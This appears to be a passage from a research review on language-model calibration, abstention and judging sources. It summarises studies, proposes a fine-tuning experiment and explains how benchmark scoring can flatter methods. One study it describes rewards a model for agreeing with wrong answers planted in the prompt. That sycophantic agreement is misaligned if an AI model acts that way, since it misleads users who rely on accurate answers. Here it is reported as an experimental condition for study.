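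One of two less direct tests is the abstention rate, or how often a model says "I don't know". *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compared models trained on replies that expressed low or high belief in their own competence. The low-belief models abstained more often, by 7 to 9 percentage points in three runs of a Llama model, 12 in a Gemma model and 16 in a Qwen model. The abstention rate can therefore rise a good deal when a model learns only to think poorly of itself, which is a reason to distrust the rate as evidence of self-knowledge.

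*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained the opposite of source skepticism. It rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, then compared its calibration with that of a model given neutral fine-tuning. Calibration was somewhat worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reward also favored confident wording, so this wasn't a clean test of how learning to agree with wrong answers affects calibration.

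Some evidence suggests that training could transfer between confidence and abstention. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence affected abstention about ten times as much as the alternatives they examined, such as how easily the relevant facts could be looked up. Training that made this confidence more accurate might therefore improve abstention too. No comparable result links confidence or abstention to judging sources.

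The missing experiment would need three training sets, one for each behavior, on the same subject and with equal numbers of examples. Adding a neutral control and running each of the four conditions five times would produce 20 fine-tuned models. Researchers would then test every model on all three behaviors, in the training subject and in a new one, without reminders.

Each pattern of results would suggest a different explanation. If training gave the model a more cautious character, all three thresholds should move, whichever behavior it practiced. If training improved the model's assessment of its own knowledge, confidence and abstention should both improve, while judgment of sources should stay the same. Only a more general habit of weighing evidence would improve discrimination in all three.

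### Benchmarks that flatter a method

The share of correct decisions is the easiest measure to misread, because it depends on how hard the questions are. Park and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash correctly said whether it knew a trivia answer 91% of the time, more often than GPT-5.2 (85%) or Claude Sonnet 4.5 (82%). But its d′ was the lowest of the three, at 0.68 against 0.94 and 0.95. It answered 93% of the questions correctly and nearly always said that it knew, so it would have scored higher by saying so every time. On a very hard benchmark, a model can score well by usually saying that it doesn't know. The small model in the experiment with fictional facts was right about its own knowledge 76% of the time before it had learned any of them, mostly because it said that it didn't know.

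*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks favor guessing because they score "I don't know" as a wrong answer. A benchmark made up only of unanswerable questions instead favors a model that always says "I don't know."

Benchmarks that collect both confidence and abstention can go wrong because a model that declines to answer may still state a confidence, and it isn't clear what the number refers to. If it writes "I don't know, 90%", it may be 90% sure that it doesn't know. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) found that the confidence stated alongside abstentions varied far more between models than calibration on real answers did.

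Suppose a model answers 60 questions with a calibration error of 0.05 and declines 40, stating 90% confidence each time it declines. If the declined questions count as wrong answers and are grouped separately by confidence, the overall error is 0.39. If the model instead states 0% confidence when it declines, the error is 0.03, even though its answers are the same. Calculating calibration only on real answers and reporting abstention separately avoids this problem.

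Developers can also unintentionally overstate how well a method works when they choose how strongly to apply it. Jin and colleagues explain that as training spreads a model's probabilities more evenly, the model moves from overconfidence toward underconfidence and may be well calibrated at some point in between. If a developer tries ten strengths and reports only the best test result, it mainly shows that some strength works on that benchmark. The developer should choose the strength on separate questions, fix it, and then test on several benchmarks of different difficulty. At least one should be easy enough that the control is underconfident, because a method that only lowers confidence will do worse than the control there.
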